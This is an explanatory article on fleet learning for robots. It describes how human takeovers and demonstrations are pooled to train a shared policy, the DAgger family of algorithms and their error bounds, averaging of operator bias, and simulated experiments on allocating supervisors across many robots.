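# Training Shared AI Models on Pooled Human Takeovers and Demonstrations

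## How a human takeover becomes training data for a whole fleet

Fleet learning means training one control model on data from many machines, such as robot arms at packing tables, delivery robots or self-driving cars, and running it on all of them. The machines act on their own most of the time. When one gets into trouble, a person takes over, on site or remotely, and later hands control back. The machine can record the takeover, and engineers can train the shared model on the recording, so that a correction made on one machine changes how all the others move. Companies took up the idea before academic researchers gave it much attention. The term spread after Elon Musk used it in 2016 for Tesla's driver-assistance software, according to roboticist Ryan Hoque's *Interactive fleet learning* (Robohub, 2023).

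A machine's policy is the trained model that turns what the machine senses into its next action. A fleet is a group of machines that do similar work in separate places and all run the same policy, which engineers update using data from every machine. The operator is the person who watches a machine and can take control of it.

### From a slip to a new policy

In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a project of Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI, two-armed robots pack phones into boxes. A robot sets a phone case aside, lays a manual on it and puts a charging cable into its compartment. It picks up the charger with the left gripper, passes it to the right gripper in mid-air, stands it in its compartment and tips it flat. It then adds the case, the manual and the phone, and presses the lid shut. The task takes two to three minutes, and an early error can spoil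 later steps.

Suppose the charger twists in the gripper during the handover and jams against the edge of its compartment. The operator sees this, takes control, backs the arm away, straightens the charger, seats it and lets the policy carry on with the phone case. A takeover is the event in which the operator takes control. The correction is what the operator does with the arms until handing control back. A rollout is the whole recorded attempt, whether or not it includes a takeover.

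For each time step of an attempt, the record holds images from three cameras (one on the robot's head and one on each wrist), the positions of the seven joints in each arm, the state of the two grippers, the action the robot carried out, and a flag showing whether the policy or a person produced that action. At the end, the operator labels the attempt a success or a failure. A typical phone-packing attempt comes to about 3,500 time steps and 1.58 gigabytes. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023) used a similar format in *Robot Learning on the Job*, storing the state, the action, a reward for completing the task, and a tag marking each step as demonstration, robot or intervention.

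Without the flag, training would copy the twist of the charger along with the rescue. In the phone-packing project, engineers kept only successful attempts and trained the policy to imitate only the human stretches. The policy predicts thirty actions at a time, about one second of movement, so a stretch counted only if a person had supplied every action in it. A half-second takeover in the middle of an attempt therefore gives the policy nothing to learn from. The engineers also dropped the first moments after each switch, when operators tend to hesitate or jerk the controls. During training they ignored the examples that the policy fitted worst, though they acknowledged that a poor fit does not show that the human action was wrong. Operators had produced 58 per cent of the frames in the 978 phone-packing attempts gathered this way, so a takeover in such data often covers a large part of the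 task.

*SOP* (2026) describes how an earlier AgiBot system, tested on ten robots, pools these records. Each robot stores an attempt locally and, when the attempt ends, uploads it to a cloud store that holds every robot's records and an older set of human demonstrations. A training program draws examples from both, giving each task equal weight, and updates the policy while the robots keep working. It publishes new parameters every 25 training steps. The robots download them within seconds or tens of seconds but switch to them only between attempts, so that no record mixes two versions of the policy. In the phone-packing project, the policy ran on cloud servers that sent actions to the robots, so the robots did not need to download updates.

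The loop of collecting, pooling, retraining and redeploying can also run more slowly. Liu and colleagues worked in rounds, deploying the current policy while training its successor on everything collected so far. At either speed, each new policy makes somewhat different mistakes, which people correct in the next batch of takeovers.

### Why clean demonstrations leave a gap

People first have to demonstrate the work, because there is not yet a policy to correct. A demonstration is a whole task performed by a person controlling the machine. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes the usual method, teleoperation, in which a person uses controls linked to the robot to steer it through a task such as folding a shirt or pouring water, while a computer records the robot's state and the camera images. In training, the model predicts the next action from one instant of the recording and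 is then adjusted to reduce the difference between its prediction and what the person did. This supervised training of a policy to reproduce recorded human actions is called behaviour cloning.

Current fleets usually start from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and a written instruction such as "Pack the phone" and outputs movements. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then adapts the model to a particular task by training it further on demonstrations of that task.

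A policy trained this way has a weakness that more of the same data does little to fix. Skilled demonstrators rarely jam the charger, so the recordings contain few jammed chargers. When the policy makes a small error, the next camera image looks unlike anything in its training data. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong, which leads to an even less familiar situation. This gap between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets when it acts is called distribution shift. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trace the problem to ordinary supervised learning's assumption that a model's inputs do not depend on its earlier outputs, which is false for a machine that acts. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the task's length.

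Collecting more demonstrations helps only where demonstrators happen to get into trouble, and nobody can list in advance the errors that a given policy will make. Takeovers avoid this problem because the policy itself brings the machine into a difficult situation and the operator then shows a way out. In *SOP*, three hours of supervised running on the robots improved a half-trained policy far more than 80 additional hours of demonstrations did.

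Ross and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure called dataset aggregation, or DAgger. The policy acts, an expert supplies the right action for every situation it reaches, and training restarts on these new pairs combined with all earlier data. Over repeated rounds, the dataset comes to cover the situations the policy is likely to encounter.

### Who decides when a person takes over

DAgger in its original form suits human experts badly. The expert has to name the right action at each moment while someone or something else is driving. In one variant a weighted coin toss at each time step settles whether the expert's action or the policy's goes to the motors. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, pointed out that people steer by feeling the response of the thing they steer. If the response comes only some of the time, the controls seem to lag, drivers overcorrect, and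 the recorded actions get worse. Their remedy was to leave the switch entirely to the human. Human-gated DAgger, or HG-DAgger, runs as follows:

1. An expert records demonstrations, and behaviour cloning turns them into a first policy.
2. The policy controls the machine while the expert watches.
3. When the expert judges that the machine has entered an unsafe situation, the expert takes control.
4. The expert steers back to safety without interruption. Only during this time does the system record expert actions, each paired with what the policy's sensors registered at that moment.
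5. The expert hands control back, and the policy continues.
6. After a set number of attempts, the new pairs join all earlier data, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.
7. Steps 2 to 6 repeat with the new policy.

The machine's action is g × (human action) + (1 − g) × (policy action), where g is 1 while the expert judges the situation unsafe and 0 otherwise. Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a car that had to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. The obstacles were simulated even when the car was real. The expert took over by turning the steering wheel and gave control back by pressing a button. The first policy was trained on 10,000 recorded actions, and each of five rounds was meant to add 2,000 more. The last round fell short because by then the policy got into trouble too rarely.

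Two features of the set-up affect everything built on it. First, the human has more information than the policy, so a driver may brake for something no sensor registers, and the record then contains the braking without its cause. Second, the data include only what the expert noticed and thought worth correcting. Kelly and colleagues add that their method is unsuitable where a person cannot quickly recognise danger and react to it.

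The alternative is robot-gated collection, in which software on the robot determines when to request human help. EnsembleDAgger, which Kelly and colleagues built on, trains several networks and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The policy may act only while uncertainty stays below a threshold, but the method gives no rule for choosing that threshold. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) works within a limit on human help and reserves it for situations that are novel or risky.

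Whether the robot or the operator decides when a human takes over is partly a matter of taste with one machine, but with a hundred it becomes a staffing problem. According to the Robohub account, people tire and cannot watch many robots at once. In the system it describes, intended for ten or more robots per person, every robot computes a priority score and the available humans are sent to the robots with the highest scores. The drawback is that a robot that is confidently wrong does not request help. Liu and colleagues considered robot-gated control but decided against it because they wanted a person to guarantee that every task got done. The phone-packing fleet and *SOP* also leave the decision to the operator.

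The choice of gate affects which errors enter the pool as well as how the work is divided. However much data is pooled, human gating leaves out the errors that operators overlook, and robot gating leaves out the errors that the software fails to flag.

### Three kinds of data in the pool

Demonstrations are the oldest type of data in the mix, and they are expensive to collect because each hour takes a robot and a person. Potter notes that operators often get no sense of touch through the controls and that, as he understands it, only a fraction of what they record is useful for training. But demonstrations show the task from start to finish, which a new policy needs before anyone can sensibly correct it.

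Corrections cover fewer situations, but they cover the ones where the current policy fails. Their timing is also informative, because a takeover suggests that the operator disapproved of what the robot did in the seconds before. Liu and colleagues therefore put the robot's actions just before each takeover in a separate class and gave them less weight in training, while giving the corrections more.

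The third ingredient is the machines' own attempts with outcome labels. A person judges the result of each attempt and resets the table, but supplies no movements. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning while Deploying* that pure imitation of human actions wastes most of what a fleet produces, because it has no principled way to use autonomous successes, failures, recoveries and half-finished work. However, a single label for a failed three-minute attempt does not show which of several thousand actions caused the failure.

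Engineers have found more than one way round that. In the later stage of *Learning from Fleet Experience*, with up to 96 robots and no further corrections, the policy imitated only successful attempts. The team used the last seconds before each failure to search for similar moments in the successes, then trained on those moments more often. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, pooled all three kinds of data. They trained a value function, which estimates how well an attempt will turn out from a given situation. They used it to compute each action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the policy's usual action in that situation. They then trained the policy on both good and bad actions, each labelled good or bad, and instructed it to produce good ones when deployed.

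In that scheme, Amin and colleagues marked every human correction as good, whatever the value function estimated. They call this reasonable if experts always correct well. In the same paper, they write that taking over disrupts the task and that even experts cannot keep the quality of their interventions constant. Both statements are fair, but the second casts doubt on the assumption behind the first.

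### What pooling has to prove

The case for a shared policy depends partly on whether more machines and operators produce a better policy or only more data. On the three hardest of the five tasks in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, training on corrections from one robot and one operator could leave the policy performing worse than it did after SFT. The engineers suspect that it had adapted too closely to one workstation and one person's way of working. More stations and people should reduce this problem, but each additional operator also brings a different technique, and the policy has to combine them all into one behaviour.

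Human errors also enter the training data. An operator may take over too late, fix one problem but cause another, or press "success" on a box whose lid is not quite shut. The record stores these errors in the same format as good work. If the errors differ from person to person, a large pool may dilute them, but it will not dilute a shared bias, an error that all operators make in the same direction. If a lagging video link makes everyone react half a second late, the model will learn that delay no matter how many operators contribute.

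## What theory promises when corrections are pooled, and what it assumes

Early mathematical work on learning from corrections assumed an ideal expert, who has no bias and can name the right action in any situation. Under that assumption, corrections have a clear advantage over demonstrations, although later work has narrowed the advantage. Real operators violate the assumption in several ways, and for some of these violations it is possible to calculate how much pooling helps.

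### How a small error grows

Take a task of T steps, each of which costs between 0 (all is well) and 1 (complete failure at that moment). After behaviour cloning, the policy differs from the expert at a fraction ε of steps, counting only the situations that arise when the expert drives. Ross and colleagues compare the expected total cost of an attempt under each:

cost(policy) ≤ cost(expert) + T²ε

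At each of the T steps, the machine has a chance ε of slipping. In the worst case, a slip leaves it lost for the rest of the attempt, which is at most T steps. Multiplying the T chances by ε and by a loss of up to T steps gives T²ε, which is where the square comes from. On some problems, the loss does grow this fast.

Now let ε be the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards and finishes the task. The inequality becomes:

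cost(policy) ≤ cost(expert) + uTε

To see why, imagine a series of hybrid drivers. In each one, the policy drives the first part of the task and the expert drives the rest. The series starts with the expert driving all T steps and ends with the policy driving all of them, with one more step transferred to the policy each time. A transfer affects the result only if the two would act differently at that step, which happens with average probability ε. When they do differ, the transfer worsens the expected result by at most u, because the expert finishes the task. Adding up the T transfers gives a bound of uTε.

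With T = 200, ε = 0.001 and u = 3, the policy makes about one mistake every five attempts. If a mistake can spoil up to 200 steps, the bound on the extra damage is 40 per attempt. If the expert can always limit the damage from a mistake to 3, the bound is 0.6. Using the same ε in both formulas slightly favors corrections, because an error rate of one in a thousand is harder to reach in the unusual states a policy gets into than on the expert's own runs.

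The value of u stays small, however long the task is, if an expert can get the machine back to normal within a few steps. But u can be as large as T when one early slip ruins the whole attempt, and then the advantage disappears. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) calls recovery within a single step often a very strong requirement. For problems that are feasible but that plain behaviour cloning cannot easily solve, it proposes changes to the training loss that correct for distribution shift, but these changes also rely on this kind of recovery.

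### The algorithm and the no-regret argument

DAgger is a way to make ε small in the situations that count. In full, it runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset and any policy.
2. In round i, let the machine act. At each step it takes the expert's action with probability β and the current policy's action otherwise. In the first round β is usually 1, so the first batch consists of ordinary demonstrations.
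3. For every situation the machine visits, record what the expert would do there, whoever was driving.
4. Add these pairs to the dataset and train the next policy on all of it.
5. After N rounds, keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert's share β has to fall towards zero over the rounds. Dropping it to zero right after the first round often worked best in practice.

Retraining on old mistakes may not help with new ones, because each new policy reaches new situations. Ross and colleagues address this by treating the rounds of training as a repeated game. In each round, the learner commits to a policy and is then judged on the situations that policy reaches. Regret is the average error of the policies used, minus the average error of the best single policy in hindsight. A method is no-regret if its regret shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. Choosing the policy that best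 fits all the data so far in each round is no-regret if the training loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction from a single lowest point.

Suppose a single policy could match the expert on the whole collected dataset with error ε. By the no-regret property, the policies used then have an average error of at most ε plus a shrinking remainder, where each policy's error is measured in the situations it reaches itself. At least one of them does no worse than this average, so it has a low error rate in its own situations, as the uTε bound requires.

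The guarantee requires many rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number is of order uT with unlimited attempts per round, or 600 in the example above, and of order u²T², or 360,000, with only a few attempts per round. Far fewer rounds have been enough in experiments. Ross and colleagues had a person teach a program to steer in a racing game on a track that floats in space, adding one lap of data per round. After 15 rounds the program never fell off, whereas a program trained only on the person's own laps did not improve with more of them. In a Super Mario game, where a planning program served as the expert, the cloned policy kept getting stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped well before reaching them and so never demonstrated how to get free.

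*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, cautions that the improved bounds depend on the no-regret property and on a loss achievable in the visited situations, and that they do not guarantee performance with finite data. The large neural networks in today's fleets do not have a strongly convex loss. The argument also assumes that one policy can match the expert everywhere, and that the expert labels every situation and gives the same label whenever a situation recurs.

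### A narrower advantage, and where it widens again

The contrast between T² and T was a standard argument for interactive collection until Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the gap came from how earlier work had analysed behaviour cloning. They train with the logarithmic loss, already common in practice, which raises the probability that the policy gives to the recorded actions. They then measure the probability that the policy departs from the expert at any point in an attempt, instead of counting errors at each step. The two follow the same path until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whichever of them is choosing the actions, and no amplification occurs. With n demonstrations the probability falls in proportion to 1/n, however long the task, and a departure adds at most T to the total error.

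In the worked example this still gives about 0.2 × 200 = 40. The two analyses differ when the task becomes twice as long and the number of demonstrations stays the same. In the older analysis, the error per step stays at 0.001, so the bound quadruples to 160. In the newer one, the chance of a departure per attempt stays at 0.2, so the bound only doubles to 80. Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can beat this rate in general, even when mistakes are easy to recover from.

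Their result assumes that the same policy is used at every step, which is true of nearly all modern systems. It also assumes that the expert is deterministic and that the learner's model can represent the expert exactly. People satisfy neither condition. When the expert's actions vary at random, the quadratic dependence on T can return for both interactive methods and behaviour cloning. Foster and colleagues also construct cases in which interaction helps enormously. In one, the expert's first move is very hard to imitate but a clumsy version of it is easy to correct, so DAgger can learn the correction, whereas behaviour cloning has to learn the move itself. They call the example somewhat contrived, but it resembles picking up a charger awkwardly and then adjusting the grip.

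Part of the dispute is whether to count whole labelled attempts, as Foster and colleagues do, or labelled steps, as Li and Zhang (2024) do in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*. Li and Zhang analyse a version of DAgger that asks the expert about one situation per attempt. Its guarantee is better than behaviour cloning's as long as such a label costs well under R/u times as much as one step of a demonstration, where R is the largest total penalty an attempt can incur. With R = 200 and u = 3, the break-even ratio is about 67. On several of four simulated control tasks, the method matched or beat behaviour cloning with half as many labels. Li and Zhang also show that starting with demonstrations and then adding interactive labels is never much worse than using either source alone, which is reassuring for fleets that work in this order. They leave the cost of takeovers to later work,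 but note that a short burst of correction may cost less than labelling each of its steps separately.

Robots raise a further difficulty because their actions are continuous. Foster's argument applies only if the policy reproduces the expert's action exactly most of the time, and no policy reproduces a joint angle exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can then grow exponentially with T. This can happen even in a system where disturbances die away by themselves, if the learned policy is smooth and chooses one action at a time. Their proof uses two physical systems that look the same in the demonstrations. Any such policy that imitates the expert well makes small deviations grow in one of the two.

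*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) weakens this case for corrections by offering two remedies that need none. If the machine is stable by itself, as a robot arm following position commands usually is, it is enough for the policy to predict a run of actions and carry them out without taking new observations in between. The phone-packing policy already works this way, with thirty actions at a time. If the machine is not stable, the engineers can add random noise to the expert's movements while recording, so that the demonstrations contain many small recoveries. This noise covers situations close to the expert's path but will hardly ever produce a charger jammed sideways in its compartment, so takeovers are still useful for problems like that.

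Corrections have the largest advantage over demonstrations when the expert makes mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert who takes the right action with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws one from an error distribution. The learner's goal is to match the expert without the errors. With demonstrations alone, the amount of data needed for a task of T steps can grow like (1 − η)^(−(T + 2)), even if the learner knows exactly how the expert errs. For T = 200, that is a factor of about 8 when 1 per cent of actions are wrong and about 32,000 when 5 per cent are. In the worst case, one error spoils everything after it, and at 5 per cent only about one 200-step demonstration in 28,500 contains no errors. If the same unreliable expert labels the situations that the learner reaches, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with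 T.

Sriraman and colleagues tested this on small language models that had to add 31 numbers step by step, learning from a teacher with a 20 per cent chance of going wrong at each token. Models trained with behaviour cloning or the usual interactive methods learned nothing. Only the variants derived from the new theory worked, and they reached perfect accuracy. In this experiment, interaction helped only when combined with a training objective that allowed for the teacher's errors.

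A person may also see things that the machine's sensors miss, in which case no policy can represent what the person does. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) considers models that cannot represent the expert. It finds little hope, in the worst case, that an efficient method learning from recordings alone can keep errors from growing with the length of the task. It leaves open whether access to the expert would avoid this problem.

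### When the operator holds the switch

In all these interactive methods, the expert gives feedback while the policy controls the machine, but an operator who takes over also changes where the machine goes next. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting behaviour with the same kind of formula as human-gated DAgger, except that g is the chance that the operator is in control. Because operators tend to step in when progress has stalled, g depends on the recent part of the attempt as well as the current moment, whereas DAgger's coin toss β does not depend on what happened earlier in the attempt.

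The theory tightly limits how much the expert may drive. Ross and colleagues show that the situations visited under the mixture differ from the policy's own by at most 2Tβ, where 2 means completely different. The bound is therefore informative only if β is below 1/T, or one step in 200 in the example. In the phone-packing data, operators produced 58 per cent of the frames. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because β assumes that control is drawn independently at every step, while takeovers come in long blocks. Still, a large part of such a dataset records situations that a person steered the robot into.

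Suppose a charger jams, and the operator pulls the arm well back, turns the gripper and comes in again from above. The first second shows what to do about a jam. The rest is a good demonstration of a fresh approach, but from positions the policy might never have reached alone. If the operator bumps the phone case on the way and straightens it, the recording also shows how to recover from a bump the policy would not have caused. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) argues that letting people choose when to hand back control improves the quality of their actions but makes the situations they cover less like the policy's own. It proposes estimating how far the policy tends to stray from a recorded correction, then generating extra examples that start slightly off the recorded path and lead back to it. In the paper's simulated tests, a planning program stood in for the operator,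 so the method has not yet been tested on human corrections.

Takeovers also leave most of the policy's own steps without a label. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) argue in *Learning from Interventions* that learning a policy that is optimal everywhere requires asking the expert everywhere, so they aim to avoid takeovers rather than match the expert. If the operator leaves the machine alone, they count its action as good enough. If the operator steps in, they count the situation as bad and the correction as a near-optimal way back. These judgements become constraints on a value function, which lets the method use information that human-gated DAgger discards. However, the method also counts an error as good enough if the operator fails to notice it.

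A fleet with operators on duty may not need a policy that can finish every task alone. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies policies that can stop and hand over to the expert. One of its measures, switched regret, is the cost of the whole episode, including the part the expert finishes, minus the cost of an episode the expert does alone. A policy that handed over at the first step would have zero switched regret, so the measure is hard to interpret without the handover rate.

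### What more operators can average away

The expert's cost appears on the right-hand side of both inequalities, the one with T²ε and the one with uTε. More rounds of DAgger bring the policy closer to the expert but don't correct the expert's own errors. If every operator sets the charger down 2 millimetres too far left, a policy that imitates them perfectly will do the same.

A simple model separates the errors that pooling removes from those it keeps. Suppose that many operators correct the same situation, and that each recorded label is the sum of four parts:

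label = right action + b + operator's own bias + noise

The shared bias b is the same for everyone. The operators' own biases average zero across people and have variance τ². The noise differs from one label to the next and has variance σ². If K operators give n labels each and the policy learns the average, then b stays as it is, the personal biases average out over K people, and the noise averages out over all Kn labels. The expected squared error is therefore:

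b² + τ²/K + σ²/(Kn)

The table uses invented figures of b = 2 mm, τ = 3 mm and σ = 6 mm for placing a charger. The typical error is the square root of the sum.

| Operators (K) | Labels from each (n) | b² | τ²/K | σ²/(Kn) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 4 | 9 | 0.72 | 3.7 mm |
| 1 | unlimited | 4 | 9 | 0 | 3.6 mm |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 2.4 mm |
| 10 | 50 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 2.2 mm |
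| 100 | 50 | 4 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 2.0 mm |

Even an unlimited number of labels from one operator barely reduces the error, because that operator's habit remains. Spreading the same 50 labels over ten operators reduces it far more. Adding operators beyond ten helps only a little, and no number of them brings the error below 2 mm.

The formula assumes that everyone contributes equally and independently, and real fleets can violate both assumptions. If one of 100 operators supplies half the labels, personal biases average out only as well as they would with about four equal contributors. When a company trains all its operators in the same way, τ shrinks, but some formerly personal habits may become part of b. Experiments are needed to measure τ and b among real operators.

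Sriraman and colleagues give a related condition for choices between distinct actions. Suppose the expert errs at most a fraction α of the time, and no single wrong action accounts for more than a fraction ρ of the errors. The right action then appears with probability at least 1 − α, and any wrong one with probability at most αρ. The right action is certain to be the most common if 1 − α > αρ, or equivalently if α(1 + ρ) < 1. If operators are wrong 60 per cent of the time but spread their errors evenly over ten alternatives, the right action appears in 40 per cent of labels and each wrong one in 6 per cent. If every error is the same wrong action, that action appears in 60 per cent of labels, and collecting more labels would not correct the result.

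Differences in skill can help sort good actions from bad. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat each demonstrator's data as a mixture of good and poor actions in unknown proportions. They train a classifier to guess who produced each action. If some demonstrators are more skilled than others, good actions make up a larger share of the skilled demonstrators' data, and the classifier's guesses can be used to separate the actions into two groups. The data don't show which group is good, so an expert checks five examples, although checking one worked about as well.

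In simulation, with six artificial demonstrators whose share of good actions ranged from 10 to 90 per cent, the first stage of the method sorted almost every action correctly. When all the shares lay between 5 and 15 per cent, only 43 to 79 per cent of the actions it marked as good were good, though later training corrected most of these errors. The first stage relies on differences in skill, so it could not sort the actions of equally skilled demonstrators. It also cannot detect a shared bias, b, because b affects the best operator's actions as much as the worst's. Detecting b requires evidence from outside the labels, such as a measurement of where the charger ended up.

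### Left, right or straight ahead

The averaging formula also assumes that there is one right action and that operators' actions scatter around it, but often there are several right actions. Wang and Kantor give the example of an obstacle straight ahead, which a robot can pass on the left or on the right. Averaging those two actions would steer the robot into the obstacle.

Suppose half the operators steer left around an obstacle and half steer right. A policy trained to minimise squared error will steer straight at it. If left is −1 and right is +1, a policy that outputs a has an average squared error of a² + 1, which is smallest at a = 0. Straight ahead fits the data best, although no operator chose it. A bigger pool makes this worse in one respect, because it brings the policy's output more reliably close to the middle. In the formula above, each operator's choice of side would have counted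 as that operator's own bias and been averaged away.

Many current policies avoid this by learning a distribution over actions instead of a single best guess. A diffusion policy is a common type. In training, a program adds random noise to recorded actions, and the network learns to estimate that noise from the noisy action and the camera images. To act, the robot starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise in small steps until a usable action remains. Different random starts can lead to the left-hand or right-hand path, but seldom to the gap between them. Predicting several actions at once also helps, because the robot then keeps to one side for a while instead of choosing again at every step. Simchowitz and colleagues found in simulation that both techniques reduce compounding errors even when the expert has only one strategy.

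A policy that learns the whole distribution of labels and samples from it reproduces the noise and personal habits that averaging would remove. In the charger example, a policy that reproduced the full spread of labels would have an expected squared error of b² + τ² + σ² = 49, a typical error of 7 mm, whether the pool held one operator or a thousand. If one correction in ten is a blunder, such a policy will blunder about one time in ten. Choosing the most probable action instead of sampling one would restore most of the benefit of averaging without averaging left and right together, as long as the model estimates the probabilities well.

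The operator's strategy may also clash with the policy's. An operator taking over can't see what the robot would have done next, so they may grasp an object from the right when the policy was about to grasp it from the left. Both grasps work, but Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that strictly imitating such corrections can leave the policy with an unwanted mixture of methods. They instead use corrections as hints in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error to earn more reward. Every step of a takeover earns a small bonus, which draws the policy towards what the operator did. The bonus fades as takeovers become rarer, and the choice of grasp then depends on success at the task. The bonus must not count towards the value of the steps before the takeover, or the policy would learn to make mistakes that prompt one.

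## Simulated fleets with few supervisors and many robots

The theory assumes that an expert is available whenever the policy needs help. In a fleet, several robots may need help while every operator is busy, so some robots must wait. The choice of which robots wait also affects the training data, because the shared policy learns only from robots that receive help. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this allocation problem and tests solutions on 100 simulated robots.

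### Who gets the next free operator

The problem has N robots and M humans, with N much larger than M. The robots work on separate copies of the same task. At each time step, an allocation rule produces an N × M matrix with a 1 where a human is helping a robot and a 0 elsewhere. Each human can help at most one robot at a time, and each robot can get help from at most one human. A human can help by steering the robot, which adds training data. If the robot has fallen or is permanently stuck, the human instead performs a hard reset, which returns the robot to a starting position but adds no data.

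The rule runs as follows at every step:

1. Software gives each robot a priority score, based on its situation and the current policy.
2. A human in the middle of a hard reset finishes it.
3. A human who is steering continues for at least a minimum time, which prevents constant switching between robots.
4. After the minimum time, the human stays if the robot still has high priority and otherwise becomes free.
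5. Free humans go to the unassisted robots with the highest scores. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if humans are idle.

The software therefore ends takeovers as well as starting them.

To compare scoring rules, Hoque and colleagues defined the return on human effort:

return on human effort = (M/N) × expected value of [total reward / (1 + total human time)]

The reward is 1 for each completed task, summed over all robots and time steps. Human time is the number of 1s in all the grids, measured in hundreds of steps in the experiments. Suppose 10 humans and 100 robots complete 800 tasks with 20,000 steps of help. The return is 0.1 × 800/201, or about 0.4. A fleet that completed only 100 tasks but used 1,000 steps of help would score 0.1 × 100/11, or about 0.9. Because a fleet can score well by doing little work and rarely calling for help, the ratio needs to be read alongside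 the number of completed tasks. Hoque and colleagues saw this problem when a rule based on uncertainty alone scored very high early in one task while completing very little.

Their preferred scoring rule, C.U.R. (constraint, uncertainty, risk), gives top priority to robots that need a hard reset, since they stay idle until they get one. Second priority goes to robots in situations where several networks, each trained on a different sample of the data, output differing actions, and third to robots that another network predicts will need a reset soon. For an initial period, the rule skips robots that need resets so that humans spend their time steering and the policy improves sooner.

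In the simulations, a humanoid and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling, and a four-fingered hand had to move a cube into a goal state without dropping it. Ten supervisors, which were programs already trained on the tasks by reinforcement learning, served the 100 robots for 10,000 time steps. One baseline used supervisors only for resets and received extra demonstrations equivalent to C.U.R.'s supervisor time. Another chose robots at random, with a threshold set to use about as much supervisor time as C.U.R. Two more adapted EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, and ranked uncertain robots ahead of robots that needed resets.

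During training, C.U.R. completed the most tasks in all three simulations, and its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times higher than a baseline's. Hoque and colleagues then ran each finished policy for another 10,000 steps with resets but no steering. The table gives the average number of completed tasks over three runs.

| How the fleet used its humans | Humanoid | Four-legged robot | Hand |
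|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and resets only | 0 | 33 | 70 |
| Robots chosen at random | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| EnsembleDAgger for fleets | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| ThriftyDAgger for fleets | not tested | not tested | 4,296 |
| C.U.R. | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |
| Supervisor program in control | 894 | 293 | 21,609 |

The largest gap by far was between demonstrations and takeovers, at roughly equal human time. Which robots got help mattered much less. Choosing robots at random came within 4 per cent of C.U.R. on the humanoid and beat it by 22 per cent on the hand. C.U.R.'s lead on the hand during training probably came from rescuing more tasks, since the policy it trained ended up worse. Its preference for resets may have hurt on the hand. Hoque and colleagues suggest that when the policy could not yet do the task, each reset only gave a robot another chance to drop the cube.

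The experiments also varied the number of humans from 1 to 50. A single human could not keep up with resets. On the walking tasks, 25 humans did about as well as 50, and 10 gave the best return on human effort. Raising the minimum takeover from 5 steps to 20 or more lowered the return, because humans kept steering after the robot had recovered. Very long takeovers also resembled demonstrations.

A small physical test used four robot arms in two places half a mile apart. Each arm had to push a cube to a target by choosing one of four pushes. Two members of the research team steered the arms over the internet and reset cubes by hand. C.U.R. again did best, but by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues give two likely reasons: the risk network was harder to train on camera images, and the uncertainty score was misleading when human choices varied. When two pushes are equally good, a person may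 pick either, and the networks then disagree even though the robot needs no help.

### When a robot fails to request help

C.U.R. builds on triggers developed for single robots. *ThriftyDAgger* measures novelty by the disagreement between networks, as EnsembleDAgger does, and adds a measure of risk, because a familiar situation can still be difficult. A robot about to thread a ring over a peg may be in a position that is common in the training data, but a slight error that would be harmless in empty space ruins the attempt there.

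Another network estimates Q, the discounted probability that the policy will reach the goal after a given action in the current situation, and risk is 1 − Q. The human takes control if either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. The robot regains control only when the policy's proposed action is close to the human's and risk has fallen below a second, stricter threshold, which makes takeovers longer and less frequent.

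The user's target rate of requests determines the novelty and risk thresholds for starting a takeover. If the target is 1 per cent of steps, each threshold is set so that 99 per cent of previously visited situations score below it. In a simulated ring-threading task, novelty triggered requests in 1.15 per cent of steps and risk in 0.79 per cent, for a total of nearly twice the target.

After training with a person at a keyboard, the policy threaded the ring on its own in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for human-gated DAgger and 24 for behaviour cloning. Removing either trigger reduced the policy's successes to 49. On a physical surgical robot that routed a cable around four pegs, the policy succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts, compared with 10 for human-gated DAgger and none for behaviour cloning.

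A second ring-threading test shows how robot gating can fail. Each finished policy made 20 attempts with a human available throughout. The full method and the human-gated one succeeded every time. Without the novelty trigger, the robot succeeded in 12 attempts. LazyDAgger, an earlier method that requests help when it predicts a large difference between the robot's action and the human's, succeeded in 11. Missing requests are the more likely cause of the failures, since the version without the novelty trigger made only 0.33 requests per successful attempt, against 1.35 for the full method. Some failures may also have come from handing control back too early. A risk network is reliable only near the situations it was trained on, and in an unfamiliar one it may predict a high chance of success.

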